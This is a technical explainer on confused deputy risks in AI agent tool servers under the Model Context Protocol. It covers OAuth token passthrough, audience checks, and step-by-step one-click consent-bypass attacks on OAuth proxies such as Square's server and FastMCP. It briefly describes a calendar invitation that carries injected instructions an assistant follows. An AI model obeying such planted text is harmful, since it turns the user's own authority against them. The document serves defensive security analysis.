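# Confused deputy attacks and credential concentration in agent tool servers

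## What is a confused deputy, and why do agent tool servers become one?

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. That person doesn't need to break in or steal a password, only to send a request that the program will carry out with its own permissions. The problem is almost fifty years old, and it has returned with agent tool servers, programs that let an AI agent read mail, query databases or change code in a person's accounts. These servers can become confused deputies because they need credentials for those accounts and act on requests from software that may be relaying text from anyone.

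### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer. It tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone could run it and give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to record the use of language features in a statistics file in SYSX, so they gave it permission (a "home files license") to write to files in that directory.

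SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file, the operating system did so because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and none of them works. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL, but that was only one of several sensitive files. The output code was correct until someone gave the compiler the license, and to notice the problem, anyone would have had to check every place where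 the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and the license. The compiler could not specify to the operating system which authority to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and resources other than files also needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both name a file and carry the permission to use it.

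### A definition, and where it is too wide

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the problem to four conditions. Write a privilege as a pair (o, r), meaning an operation o on a resource r, and write Priv(p) for all the privileges of a party p. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) is not in Priv(U);
2. (o, r) is in Priv(D);
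3. U sends a request to D;
4. as a consequence of the request, D performs o on r.

In Hardy's story, the privilege is (write, BILL). The user lacked it, but the compiler had it and used it because of what the user typed.

Taken literally, though, the four conditions are too broad. The compiler's entry in the statistics file also meets them, since users could not write to that file, the compiler could, and it did so because somebody ran it. Nobody minded, because the license existed for this purpose. Many useful programs do things for people that those people may not do directly. The difference is who picked the target: the programmers had fixed the name of the statistics file in the compiler, whereas the user supplied the name BILL. Gallo adds this element, designation, in a later refinement of the definition. It is also central to an older account in *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller,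 Yee and Shapiro, 2003), in which one party grants an authorization, another names the resource, and the deputy puts the two together.

Miller and colleagues call the condition that makes this easy ambient authority, which is authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. File permissions on Unix work this way. A program presents no credential when it tries to open a file, and the request succeeds or fails according to who is running the program. Because the program never handles the permissions itself, it cannot keep one for its own bookkeeping and another for its user's requests.

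Removing ambient authority does not guarantee that a program won't become a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues point out that a program with separate, labelled credentials is still at risk if it tries every one of them whenever it needs access. The program has to keep track of what each credential is for.

### The parts of the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tool servers. The AI application, or "host", is the program the user interacts with, such as a desktop assistant or code editor. It runs a separate MCP client for each tool server it connects to. Each server offers a list of functions that the language model can call. When the model chooses a function and fills in its arguments, the client sends the call to the server, which carries it out using an upstream service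 that holds the user's data, such as a mail provider or code host.

Tool servers can be local or remote, and the difference matters for credentials. The application starts a local server as a process on the user's own machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. A remote server runs elsewhere and takes requests over the web. According to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a local server shares the application's zone of trust, while a remote one needs the same authentication and access control as any web service.

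The Model Context Protocol's current *Authorization* page, dated July 2026, follows that split. Local servers that use standard input and output should take credentials from the environment, which in practice means settings on the user's machine. The OAuth rules apply to servers on the web. A local server usually holds one person's credentials, but a remote one may hold those of thousands of people.

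### One calendar, three credentials

Suppose Ana asks a desktop assistant what she has on Thursday. The assistant reaches her calendar through a remote tool server. Three different companies run the assistant, the tool server and the calendar service. Her question travels over three legs, each with a different credential.

| Leg | Credential | Who issues it | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to the assistant | Her login session | The assistant's maker | Ana's device |
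| MCP client to tool server | The tool-server token | The authorization server that the tool server trusts | The MCP client |
| Tool server to calendar service | The calendar token | The calendar provider's authorization server | The tool server |

The tool server also has its own identifier, often with a secret, that the calendar provider uses to recognise it. Ana's assistant never holds the calendar token. It sends the tool server a function name, arguments and the tool-server token. The tool server then finds the matching calendar token and attaches it to its own request to the calendar provider.

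The calendar token is not strictly ambient authority, because the tool server's code selects it. But it works like ambient authority for the assistant, which gets access by naming a calendar and a date. Security then depends on how the tool server selects the token. Gallo proves that a confused deputy is possible whenever a program may draw on any authority it holds, regardless of where the request came from. Tying a token to its rightful holder does not change this, since in these cases the rightful holder is the one who uses it.

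### How a client gets a token

Both tokens come from OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one application act on an account elsewhere without sharing a password. The party that asks for the user's consent and issues tokens is the authorization server. The usual procedure is the authorization code flow. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, walks through it for an assistant that has never contacted a given tool server before. Applied to Ana's assistant and the tool-server token, it runs like this:

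1. The MCP client sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses it, and its refusal points to a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts.
2. The client obtains a client identifier, the name under which the authorization server will know it. An operator can assign one beforehand, or the client can get one automatically.
3. The client makes up a random secret, the verifier, and computes a hash of it, the challenge. It then opens Ana's browser at the authorization server. The web address carries the client identifier, the challenge, the permissions that the client wants, the address of the tool server, a redirect URI and usually a random state value.
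4. Ana signs in, and the authorization server asks for her consent.
5. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect URI with an authorization code, the state value and, if it follows the current recommendation, its own name.
6. The client checks the state value and the name. It then contacts the authorization server directly, without the browser, and hands over the code and the verifier.
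7. The authorization server hashes the verifier. If the result matches the challenge from step 3, it returns an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token.
8. The client repeats its first request, this time with the access token, and attaches the token to every request after that.

Anything that passes through a browser can leak, so the browser carries only a short-lived, single-use code, and the token travels over a direct connection.

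The redirect URI determines where that code is sent, so an attacker who can substitute their own address receives it. For this reason, when a tool server runs such a flow for an upstream service, the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires the redirect URI to match the registered address exactly, with no wildcards.

The state value ties the answer in step 5 to the browser session that began the flow. Without it, an attacker could make a victim's browser complete a flow that the victim never started. The same guidance requires each request to have a new, single-use value with a short lifetime, and suggests ten minutes.

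The exchange of challenge and verifier is called PKCE. A thief who intercepts the code cannot redeem it without the verifier. This protection matters more for assistants than for ordinary websites because, as Zhou and colleagues note, a program on a user's own machine cannot reliably keep a permanent secret. But PKCE proves only that whoever redeems the code also began the flow, so an attacker who began the flow has the verifier and passes the check.

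An access token also has scopes and an audience, which limit its use. Scopes are named permissions, such as permission to read calendar entries but not change them. If a call needs a scope the token lacks, the tool server should refuse the call and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask the user to grant it. The audience is the one service that should accept the token. The client names the audience when it requests the token, which is why the tool server's address appears in step 3. The Model Context Protocol requires the tool server to reject any token issued for another service.

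An access token usually expires soon. A refresh token lasts longer, and its holder can use it to get new access tokens without Ana's involvement. This lets an assistant check her calendar every morning, but a thief who stole the refresh token could also use it to keep getting access.

None of these checks covers the purpose of a call. Dissanayaka says that OAuth records consent once, when the user grants access, but hundreds of calls later the agent may act in ways the user never pictured. Ana agreed to let this client read her calendar, but the token does not record whether she asked for a particular read.

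### Guarded by one flow, client in another

So far the tool server has only checked tokens. To read Ana's calendar, it also has to get one, so it follows the same procedure, this time as a client of the calendar provider.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) authorization rules of March 2025 described how the two flows fit together. Ana's assistant starts a flow with the tool server. Before finishing it, the tool server sends her browser to the calendar provider, where she signs in and consents. The calendar provider returns an authorization code to the tool server, which exchanges the code for the calendar token and stores that token. The tool server then creates its own token, linked to the stored one, and completes the first flow by giving the assistant this new token.

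A tool server built like this is an OAuth proxy. It issues its own tokens to MCP clients and appears to the upstream service as a single client. The calendar provider's consent screen names the tool server, and the provider cannot tell whether Ana's assistant or some other program made the original request. Anyone who presents the tool-server token can make the server use the calendar token behind it.

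This double role is common on the open web. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 remote servers and found that 81 of them, or 68%, were protected by OAuth and also acted as OAuth clients to an outside service. The 119 are not a random sample. The researchers started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth, kept those where clients could register automatically, and dropped any they could not test from end to end, including 316 behind strict company access controls. The share may differ among servers inside companies.

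The four conditions in Gallo's definition now have obvious counterparts. The deputy is the tool server and the privilege is (read, Ana's calendar). An attacker lacks that privilege, the tool server has it, and the attacker needs a request that the tool server will connect with Ana's stored token. One way is to trick her browser into completing a flow that the attacker's client began. Carelessness can be enough, if the server looks up the token by a user name in the arguments and never compares it with the caller. Or the attacker can send Ana a meeting invitation with instructions in its description. When her assistant reads the invitation and follows them, the call that reaches the tool server bears her own valid token, and every check in the flow above succeeds. (Here the assistant is a deputy as well, with Ana's authority and a stranger's wording.)

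The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification acknowledges this risk in a passage headed "Confused Deputy Problem", which covers servers that act as intermediaries to other companies' services.

### How the rules grew

In the first version of MCP, the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) stated that authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification" and left clients and servers to agree on their own arrangements. The specification has since been revised four times.

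| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules |
| March 2025 | First framework, based on OAuth 2.1; a tool server may issue tokens itself; PKCE required of all clients |
| June 2025 | Tool servers check tokens, and an authorization server in a separate role issues them; clients must say which tool server a token is for |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves; clients can ask for further scopes as the need arises |
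| July 2026 | Clients must check the name of the authorization server that answered, whenever it gives one; a client's credentials are valid only with the authorization server that issued them; automatic registration in its older form deprecated |

The March changelog from the Model Context Protocol (2025) describes a "comprehensive" authorization framework, but the maintainers revised it three months later because a tool server could both issue access tokens and accept them. The June changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) reclassified tool servers as OAuth resource servers, which only accept tokens. Tool servers therefore no longer issue access tokens or handle sign-in (Parecki, 2025). One operator can still run the token issuer and the tool server on the same machine, so OAuth proxies did not disappear. The June revision also requires clients to name the tool server a token is meant for,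 with the stated aim of keeping malicious servers from obtaining tokens.

The November list of changes from the Model Context Protocol (2025) dealt mainly with how a client identifies itself to a server it has not used before. The July 2026 list from the Model Context Protocol (2026) addressed confusion between authorization servers, in which a client that uses several could mistake one server's response for another's and send its authorization code to the wrong place. That revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so each request now has to be complete on its own.

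Dissanayaka calls the July revision a decisive hardening, which is fair for the check on the authorization server's name, but most of the protection for Ana's token is older. PKCE dates from March 2025 and the audience rules from June 2025. These revisions leave the third leg mostly untouched. MCP can forbid a tool server to pass on the assistant's token, but the calendar provider decides what its own tokens permit and how long they last. Authorization is also still optional in MCP, as it was in March 2025. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the speed of change may help explain why deployed servers comply so unevenly, because a server built to the rules in April 2025 was outdated by July.

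### Misdirected authority and concentrated credentials

Ana can lose her calendar to an attacker in two quite different ways.

In a confused deputy attack, the tool server uses its authority for the wrong party. For example, it reads a calendar and gives the result to an attacker, who never sees the calendar token. The calendar provider's logs show only a known client with a valid token. Encrypting the stored token doesn't prevent this, because the tool server decrypts it whenever it needs to use it. A defence has to determine, for each call, who is asking and whether that person may access the requested resource.

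In the second case, the attacker steals the credentials. A remote tool server with ten thousand users may hold ten thousand calendar tokens, along with refresh tokens to renew them. A platform that hosts many tool servers may also hold tokens for mail, code and customer records. Someone who copies that store can call the upstream services directly, without a deputy, so even perfect checks on the server's incoming calls would not help. The damage depends on how many credentials are stored in one place, how much each permits, how long it works, and whether it works from another machine.

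Both risks arise because the tool server can act while Ana is away, and reducing one can worsen the other. An operator might connect the tool server to the calendar system through a single service account that can read everyone's entries. The operator then has only one secret to protect, but the calendar system can no longer distinguish Ana's requests from anyone else's, so only the tool server can stop her colleagues from reading her calendar through it. If the operator gives the server a separate delegated credential for each user, the calendar system can enforce each person's limits again, but the operator has ten thousand secrets to protect.

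## Why may a tool server not pass on the token it receives?

An operator who doesn't want to store ten thousand calendar tokens could leave them with the users. Ana's assistant would get a calendar token and send it with every call, and the tool server would copy it into its own request to the calendar provider. The server would need no database of secrets and no OAuth flow. The Model Context Protocol banned this arrangement, called token passthrough, in its June 2025 revision, and the ban remains in the July 2026 revision.

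### Accepting and forwarding

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance defines token passthrough as accepting a client's token without checking that it was meant for the tool server, then forwarding it to the upstream service. Skipping the check and forwarding the token are separate faults, and a server can have either one without the other.

Suppose Ana signs in to a recipe site through an authorization server that her tool server also trusts. The site receives a token for her, which its owner then presents to the tool server. If the tool server checks only the token's signature and the user's name, it treats the caller as Ana, uses her stored calendar token and returns her schedule for the week. The tool server has become a confused deputy by accepting a token meant for the recipe site, even though it did not forward that token.

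Now suppose the tool server accepts only tokens issued for it, but forwards Ana's token in a request to the calendar. The calendar should refuse the request. If it doesn't, any tool server Ana uses under the same authorization server may be able to call the calendar in her name, including one she connected only to look up train times.

Passthrough therefore cannot work if the tool server and the calendar both check a token's audience, because each would reject a token issued for the other. If passthrough works, either one of them isn't checking or the token is valid at both.

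### Ana's token at a third service

Ana's employer runs a calendar and a payroll system behind one authorization server. Many access tokens are signed lists of statements, known as claims. The main claims in Ana's calendar token are:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://cal.example.com",
  "scope": "read"
}
```

The four lines give the issuer, the user, the audience and the permission. With passthrough, the token could travel like this:

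1. The assistant sends the token to a tool server at tools.example.net. That address is not in the "aud" claim, so the tool server should refuse the token. It checks only the signature, which is genuine, and accepts.
2. The tool server forwards the token to the calendar. The calendar finds its own address in "aud" and returns Ana's entries. So far nobody has noticed anything wrong.
3. Someone who has broken into the tool server, or read a log in which it recorded the token, sends the same token to the payroll system at pay.example.com. The signature is still genuine, payroll trusts the issuer, and the scope is "read". If payroll ignores "aud", it returns Ana's payslips.

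Tokens like this one are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Step 3 works only if a second service, payroll, also fails to check the token's audience. If payroll does check, the thief can reach only the calendar. If the tool server had required a token with tools.example.net as the audience, a copy of it would not have worked at the calendar or payroll, provided both checked the audience.

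### How the audience gets into the token

An authorization server can restrict a token to one service only if it can identify the service the token is meant for. Scopes don't reliably identify it, since a scope such as "read" describes what the client may do but not where. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020), the standard also known as RFC 8707, adds a request parameter named "resource" in which the client gives the address of the intended service. The authorization server can then write a matching audience into the token, or refuse the request if it doesn't accept that address.

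In the standard's example, a client asks for access to a user's calendar and contacts in one request. It exchanges the authorization code for a token whose only audience is the calendar, and later uses the refresh token to get another for the contacts. The user has approved both at once, but the calendar service can't use its token to read the contacts.

Campbell and colleagues also allow but discourage giving one token several audiences, because each recipient can then use the token at all the others. They warn that when a host serves many customers, the address should include the part that identifies the customer, or a token for one customer's service may also work at another's. This applies to tool servers on a shared hosting platform.

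The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to send the parameter "in both authorization requests and token requests". Clients also may not send a tool server any token that came from somewhere other than that server's authorization server. Tool servers may take only tokens issued for them and "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens", so their own calls to an upstream service need a separate token. (Token exchange, in which a server trades the incoming token for a new one made for the upstream service, is one replacement for passthrough.)

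### When the authorization server doesn't cooperate

These rules require the client to request an audience and the tool server to check it, but they don't require the authorization server to write the audience into the token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* page says the binding works only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". RFC 8707 also recommends the restriction without requiring it.

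Support in widely used products is patchy. According to Keycloak's guide *Integrating with Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the open-source authorization server recognises the parameter only after an administrator turns on an experimental feature. As a workaround, the guide suggests attaching the tool server's address to each of its scopes, so that any token with one of those scopes gets the right audience. The commercial sign-in service Auth0 treats the parameter as the audience only after an administrator enables a compatibility setting. Without that setting, automatically registered clients get an error.

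Microsoft (2026) describes stricter behaviour in its Entra ID service, which issues a token only if the requested address matches the registered one character for character. Even an extra slash at the end makes the request fail. In the tokens it issues, Entra ID sets "aud" to the tool server's application identifier, not its web address, so a tool server that checks "aud" for its own address will reject valid tokens.

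Errors like these inconvenience users but expose no data. The danger is that a developer will remove the check to stop the error. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists audience mismatches and tokens that servers forwarded without proper verification in the same category of reported bugs. In one project, a mismatched claim made token validation fail and stopped the server from handling requests.

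An authorization server that silently ignores the parameter is more dangerous than one that returns an error. McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, describe an attack in which the client follows every rule. Applied to tool servers, it goes as follows:

1. An attacker sets up a tool server and lists an honest authorization server as the one it trusts.
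2. Ana's client goes to that authorization server and names the attacker's tool server in the resource parameter. The requested scopes look ordinary, and Ana consents.
3. The authorization server ignores the parameter and issues a token on the basis of the scopes alone.
4. The client sends the token to the attacker's tool server, and the attacker uses it at a legitimate service that accepts the same scopes from the same authorization server.

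In July 2026, MCP added a check on the name of the authorization server that responded. That check doesn't help here, because the response does come from the expected server. McGuinness and colleagues propose that the authorization server identify, alongside each token, the service the token is valid for. The client could then discard a token that doesn't match its request. Their proposal was still a draft in March 2026.

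Until clients have such a confirmation, the legitimate service in step 4 is the last place where the attack can be stopped, and it has little to check if the token has no usable audience. MCP lets a tool server verify in some other way ("otherwise") that it is the intended recipient, but doesn't specify how.

### How good are the reasons for the ban?

The Model Context Protocol's guidance gives several reasons for the ban, and some are better than others.

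Trust between services is the most persuasive reason for the ban. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use it at the rest, as in the payroll example. This holds even if the tool server's operator is honest and its code only forwards requests. Audience checks stop a stolen token from working at other services, but not at the one it was issued for. A tool server that obeys the ban usually still has a different calendar token for Ana, and an attacker who takes over the server can use that token at the calendar.

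The guidance also warns that passthrough could let clients get around rate limits, request validation and monitoring. Suppose the tool server lets the assistant read calendar entries but not delete them, and allows a hundred calls an hour. With passthrough, the assistant has a token that the calendar accepts, so it can call the calendar directly and avoid both limits. This is a serious objection if the token permits more than the tool server does, but it hardly matters if the server adds no controls of its own. The guidance says such a server may need controls later, which is sensible planning advice but doesn't describe an attack.

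The argument about audit logs supports the ban only if the operator replaces passthrough with a credential that identifies both Ana and the tool server. With passthrough, the calendar's log shows Ana's name and lists her assistant as the client, although the tool server sent the request, so an investigator could easily investigate the wrong program. The tool server may also be unable to tell its clients apart, because it may be unable to read a token made for another service. But replacing passthrough with a shared service account is worse, since it removes Ana from the calendar's log altogether.

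Finally, a thief with a stolen token could use a tool server that doesn't check tokens as a relay for taking data out. Someone with a valid calendar token can usually call the calendar directly, so the relay helps only when the upstream service restricts where requests come from. For example, the service might accept connections only from inside a company network or flag requests from unfamiliar addresses, and the tool server would give the thief a trusted place to call from.

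### The operators' case

Operators still have practical reasons to want passthrough. The documentation for Envoy AI Gateway, a program that sits between AI clients and tool servers, compares several ways to carry a user's identity to the service behind the gateway. Only forwarding the user's own credential needs no new infrastructure, and the documentation recommends it where that service already accepts the credential. Token exchange needs a separate token service and a trust agreement. The gateway doesn't forward client headers by default, so operators have to enable forwarding themselves.

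Another gateway, LiteLLM, has a passthrough mode in which it neither creates nor stores tokens. This reduces the danger of concentrated credentials, because a thief who copies the gateway's database finds no user tokens there. However, someone who controls the running program can still collect tokens as they pass through.

The blogger peteski22 (2025), in *MCPs identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, argues that the ban on token passthrough makes security worse. According to the post, the alternative requires OAuth in every server, so developers fall back on a fixed key that the server loads at startup, and everyone who uses that server then acts under one identity. The examples are the official tool servers of Grafana, GitHub and Stripe. They are weak evidence about the ban, because the configurations shown start a local process with one person's key, and MCP recommends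 that local servers take credentials from their environment anyway. The argument is stronger for remote servers with many users, where the ban does push operators towards shared accounts or towards OAuth proxies, which have their own consent problem.

In GitLab's *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, a developer asks whether MCP should treat proxies that only forward requests to existing services differently from servers that process them. The current rules make no such exception, and their use of the word "transit" seems to exclude one.

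A narrow exception would be defensible where the token's only audience is the downstream service, that service checks the token, and the relay bases no decision on it. The relay would then have no authority of its own for anyone to misuse, though it could still leak the token. But many tool servers also translate function calls into requests, cache results or look up stored data by user. A server that relies on a token to do any of this must check whether the token was meant for it.

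According to its documentation, LiteLLM similarly never forwards credentials that only prove a user's identity to the gateway. If an operator would have to request a wider audience for a token to make the upstream service accept it, the documentation advises using token exchange instead, because a wider audience "turns one bearer into a key for several resources".

### How common is passthrough?

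There is no evidence from live servers on missing audience checks or token passthrough. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 remote servers, but neither flaw was among the nine types they covered. The best available figures come from source code. Kraishan (2026) took a snapshot of the public MCP registry in August 2026 for *Same Name, Different Server*. The registry listed 21,643 servers, and Kraishan could fetch code for 14,353 of them.

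A scanner then searched the code for 31 textual patterns in eight classes of weakness. For passthrough, it looked for code that takes a credential from the caller and places it in the authorization header of an outgoing request. Kraishan also searched for "ambient authority", meaning here that a server gives itself permissions that are too broad. (This differs from the sense in Miller and colleagues, where the question is whether a program selects the authority it uses.)

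Pattern matching produces false alarms, so Kraishan checked 42 findings by hand in each class that had any and multiplied the raw rate by the share that were real.

| | Token passthrough | Ambient authority |
|---|---|---|
| Servers flagged | 98 | 127 |
| Raw rate | 0.68% | 0.88% |
| Real findings among those checked | 33 of 42 | 10 of 42 |
| Corrected rate | 0.54% | 0.21% |
| 95% interval for the corrected rate | 0.44% to 0.60% | 0.12% to 0.34% |

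The corrected rates amount to about 77 servers with passthrough and 30 with ambient authority. Ambient authority had appeared more common before the correction, but three quarters of the ambient-authority findings that Kraishan checked were false alarms.

The scanner flagged 2.09% of remote servers for either of the two weaknesses, against 1.25% of local servers. Kraishan points out that passthrough also matters more on a remote server, because the user's credential ends up on a machine that the user doesn't control. But these percentages aren't corrected for false alarms. Judging by the hand checks, fewer than half of the 225 flagged servers have a real problem, so some of the gap could come from false alarms being more common in remote servers' code.

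The reported rate of 0.54% is probably too low. Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two of them contained a real weakness, in both cases passthrough. Two files are too few for a new estimate, and a rate per file isn't comparable with a rate per server. Still, a miss rate of 1.7% is not small next to 0.54%, and Kraishan treats the corrected figures as lower bounds. The 14,353 servers also include many local ones that never receive an access token from a client, so the rate among servers that could pass one on must be higher.

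The scan's passthrough pattern looks for forwarded tokens, so it can't detect a server that accepts the recipe site's token and then uses its own stored credential. The scan also can't establish whether anyone runs the flagged code, or whether a gateway in front of the server has already checked the token's audience. One person did all the labelling, and the scanner read at most 40 files per repository. Kraishan could not fetch any code for 33.7% of the registry, a share that includes any hosted service whose owner keeps the source private.

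## How can one click give an attacker access to someone's connected account?

A tool server that isn't allowed to forward Ana's token needs its own calendar token, and many servers get one by acting as an OAuth proxy. In 2025, researchers found several proxies that gave an attacker access to a user's account after the user clicked a single link. The attacker received a tool-server token in the user's name without needing the user's password or calendar token. The tool server then used the user's stored credentials to carry out the attacker's requests.

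### Why operators build OAuth proxies

In a simpler design, Ana's assistant would get its token directly from the calendar provider's authorization server. But it would need a client ID there, and the provider may never have dealt with that assistant before. Dynamic client registration lets a client in this position request an ID and receive it automatically.

Most providers don't offer automatic registration. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth*, the main public research on this attack, reports that only 27 of the 660 authorization server endpoints tested, or 4%, supported it. Providers have reason to refuse, since automatic registration would let a phisher's program register too, and a flood of registrations could overload a sign-in system that the provider's other products depend on.

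Because passthrough is also forbidden, operators put a proxy in between. The operator registers the tool server once, by hand, with the calendar provider and receives a static client ID. The tool server then lets MCP clients register automatically and presents all of them to the provider under that one ID. *OAuth Proxy*, a page in the documentation for the Python tool-server framework FastMCP, lists GitHub, Google, Azure, AWS, Discord and Facebook among the providers that need such a proxy. According to its release notes (FastMCP, 2026), FastMCP first included a ready-made proxy on 31 August 2025, so developers could add one with little configuration.

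Obsidian Security sells products that monitor companies' online software, so it benefits when such flaws cause alarm. But its account is specific enough to check, and two independent advisories describe the same flaws in FastMCP.

### Two flows through one browser

A proxy runs its own flow with the calendar provider inside the one that Ana's assistant began. The attack depends on what her browser carries between them:

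1. The assistant registers with the tool server. It supplies a name and a redirect URI and receives its own client ID.
2. The assistant opens Ana's browser at the tool server's authorization page and includes that ID in the request.
3. The tool server sends the browser on to the calendar provider. This second request carries the static client ID, the tool server's own callback address and a new state value.
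4. The calendar provider asks Ana for consent and may remember her answer. It sends the browser back to the callback address with an authorization code and the state value.
5. The tool server creates an authorization code of its own and sends the browser to the assistant's redirect URI with it.

At step 5, the tool server uses the state value from step 3 to identify which client started the flow, because many flows may be in progress at once. Obsidian Security found that some servers keep a record linking each state value to a client ID and redirect URI, while others write the ID and URI into the state value itself.

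The calendar provider takes part only in steps 3 and 4, and the requests in those steps look the same whichever client began the flow. An attacker wants the code from step 5 because whoever redeems it can use the tool server as Ana.

### Consent for one client, used by another

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance gives four conditions that together make the attack possible:

- The tool server uses a static client ID with the upstream authorization server.
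- MCP clients can register with the tool server automatically.
- After the user's first consent, the upstream authorization server sets a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back on later visits.
- The tool server doesn't ask for consent to each new client before it sends the browser upstream.

Suppose Ana connected her assistant in March and approved the tool server on the calendar provider's consent screen. In May, an attacker registers a client with the same tool server, using a redirect URI on their own website. The attacker starts an authorization flow and sends Ana the link to the tool server's authorization page. When she clicks it, the tool server redirects her browser to the calendar provider under the static client ID. The provider has her earlier consent for that ID on record, so it skips the consent screen. Her browser follows the remaining redirects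 automatically, and the tool server sends its authorization code to the attacker's website.

The usual OAuth checks don't stop this. The redirect URI matches the registered one exactly, because the attacker registered it. PKCE succeeds because the attacker's client began the flow. The calendar provider sends its own code to the tool server's correct address, and the resulting tokens have the right audiences.

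The flow doesn't link Ana's consent to the client she gave it for. She agreed to let her assistant use the calendar through the tool server, but the provider recorded only her consent to the tool server. Showing the provider's consent screen every time would help little, because it names the tool server, which Ana trusts, and doesn't mention the attacker's client.

FastMCP's first proxy had this flaw. The GitHub security advisory *ghsa-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) describes it with Microsoft's Entra ID as the upstream provider. Entra ID prompts users for consent the first time they use an application and doesn't prompt them again unless someone revokes that consent. FastMCP's developers added a consent screen in version 2.13.0, which they date to 25 October 2025, four days before the advisory.

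Obsidian Security found an even weaker server, whose owner it doesn't name under the terms of the disclosure programme. The server had no consent step, and the upstream provider had marked it as a trusted client and turned off its own consent screen, so a victim didn't need to have approved anything earlier. The server also wrote the client's redirect URI into the state value and used whatever address came back. An attacker could put their own address there and send the victim straight to the upstream provider, without registering a client. A proxy can therefore be vulnerable to a one-click attack without meeting all four conditions in the guidance.

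The same server also used token passthrough. The token the attacker obtained contained the victim's user name and an access key, which worked directly on the company's underlying service.

### The attacker approves the page

The natural fix is for the tool server to show its own consent page before it sends the browser upstream. Ana would then see that an unfamiliar client is requesting access to her calendar and could refuse.

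The page helps Ana only if it shows enough about the client. Obsidian Security found servers with generic prompts that showed neither the client's name nor its redirect URI, so users couldn't recognize an unfamiliar client. The name alone isn't enough because, according to FastMCP, a client that registers automatically can claim any name, including that of Ana's real assistant. The host name in the redirect URI is better evidence, since the code will be sent to that host.

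But Obsidian Security found that an attacker could get past even a good consent page, by approving it themselves:

1. The attacker registers a client, starts a flow in their own browser and reaches the tool server's consent page.
2. They approve their own client.
3. The tool server answers with a redirect to the calendar provider. The attacker copies that address and doesn't follow it.
4. They send the address to Ana, who clicks it and arrives at the calendar provider without ever seeing the tool server's page.
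5. The provider recognises the static client ID and skips its consent screen. It returns a code for Ana's calendar to the tool server, along with the attacker's state value.
6. The tool server looks up the state value, finds an approved client and sends its own code to the attacker's redirect URI.

The tool server had recorded that somebody approved this client but not which browser the approval came from, so it couldn't detect that a different browser finished the flow. The attack is a form of cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which an attacker gets someone's browser to send a request that the person didn't intend.

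### Square's server and its first repair

Square, a payments company, ran a tool server that could look up merchant data, process transactions and manage payment infrastructure. The server had a consent page, but it accepted registrations with any redirect URI and used one static client ID with Square's authorization server. It also wrote the client's details into the state value.

Obsidian Security registered a test client with a redirect URI on a domain it controlled, approved it on Square's consent page and captured the next address. In its demonstration, the victim had already connected to the Square server with a legitimate client, so when they clicked the prepared link, Square's authorization server recognised the earlier consent and showed no prompt. The tool server then sent its authorization code to the test domain. The researchers exchanged the code for a token and used a general-purpose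 function to call Square's services as the victim, which gave them access to merchant profiles, transaction history and bank account details, within the permissions the victim had granted.

Everyone who had authorized the Square server was vulnerable to this attack. Obsidian Security demonstrated it but reports no case of criminals using it.

When Obsidian Security reported the problem, Square marked it as a duplicate of an earlier report. Square's first fix restricted which redirect URIs a client could register, which stopped new attackers from registering an address on their own website. But the check ran only at registration. The tool server still accepted earlier clients with their existing IDs and redirect URIs, so an attacker who already had a client could keep using it.

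Square could have closed that gap by deleting the old registrations or checking the address again at each authorization. Neither change would have fixed the underlying fault, which was that the approval wasn't tied to a browser. Obsidian Security says it reported its findings to the affected companies in July and August 2025 and that they fixed the problems in late September, but it doesn't describe Square's final fix.

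Restricting redirect URIs is still a useful second defence. Obsidian Security recommends allowing only addresses on the user's own machine, link types that open a particular desktop application, and websites the operator has approved. The code then goes somewhere a remote attacker normally can't read it. However, a new web-based assistant can't connect until the operator adds its address.

### The same flaw in FastMCP

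FastMCP's developers had added a consent page in October 2025, but their proxy had the same weakness as Square's. GitHub's *GHSA-RWW4-4W9C-7733* (2026), published on 31 March, describes a test with GitHub as the upstream provider. The attacker approved their own client, captured the URL that led to GitHub and opened it in the browser of a victim who was signed in to GitHub and had used the tool server before. The proxy's callback accepted any valid pair of code and state value without checking that the consent had come from the same browser.

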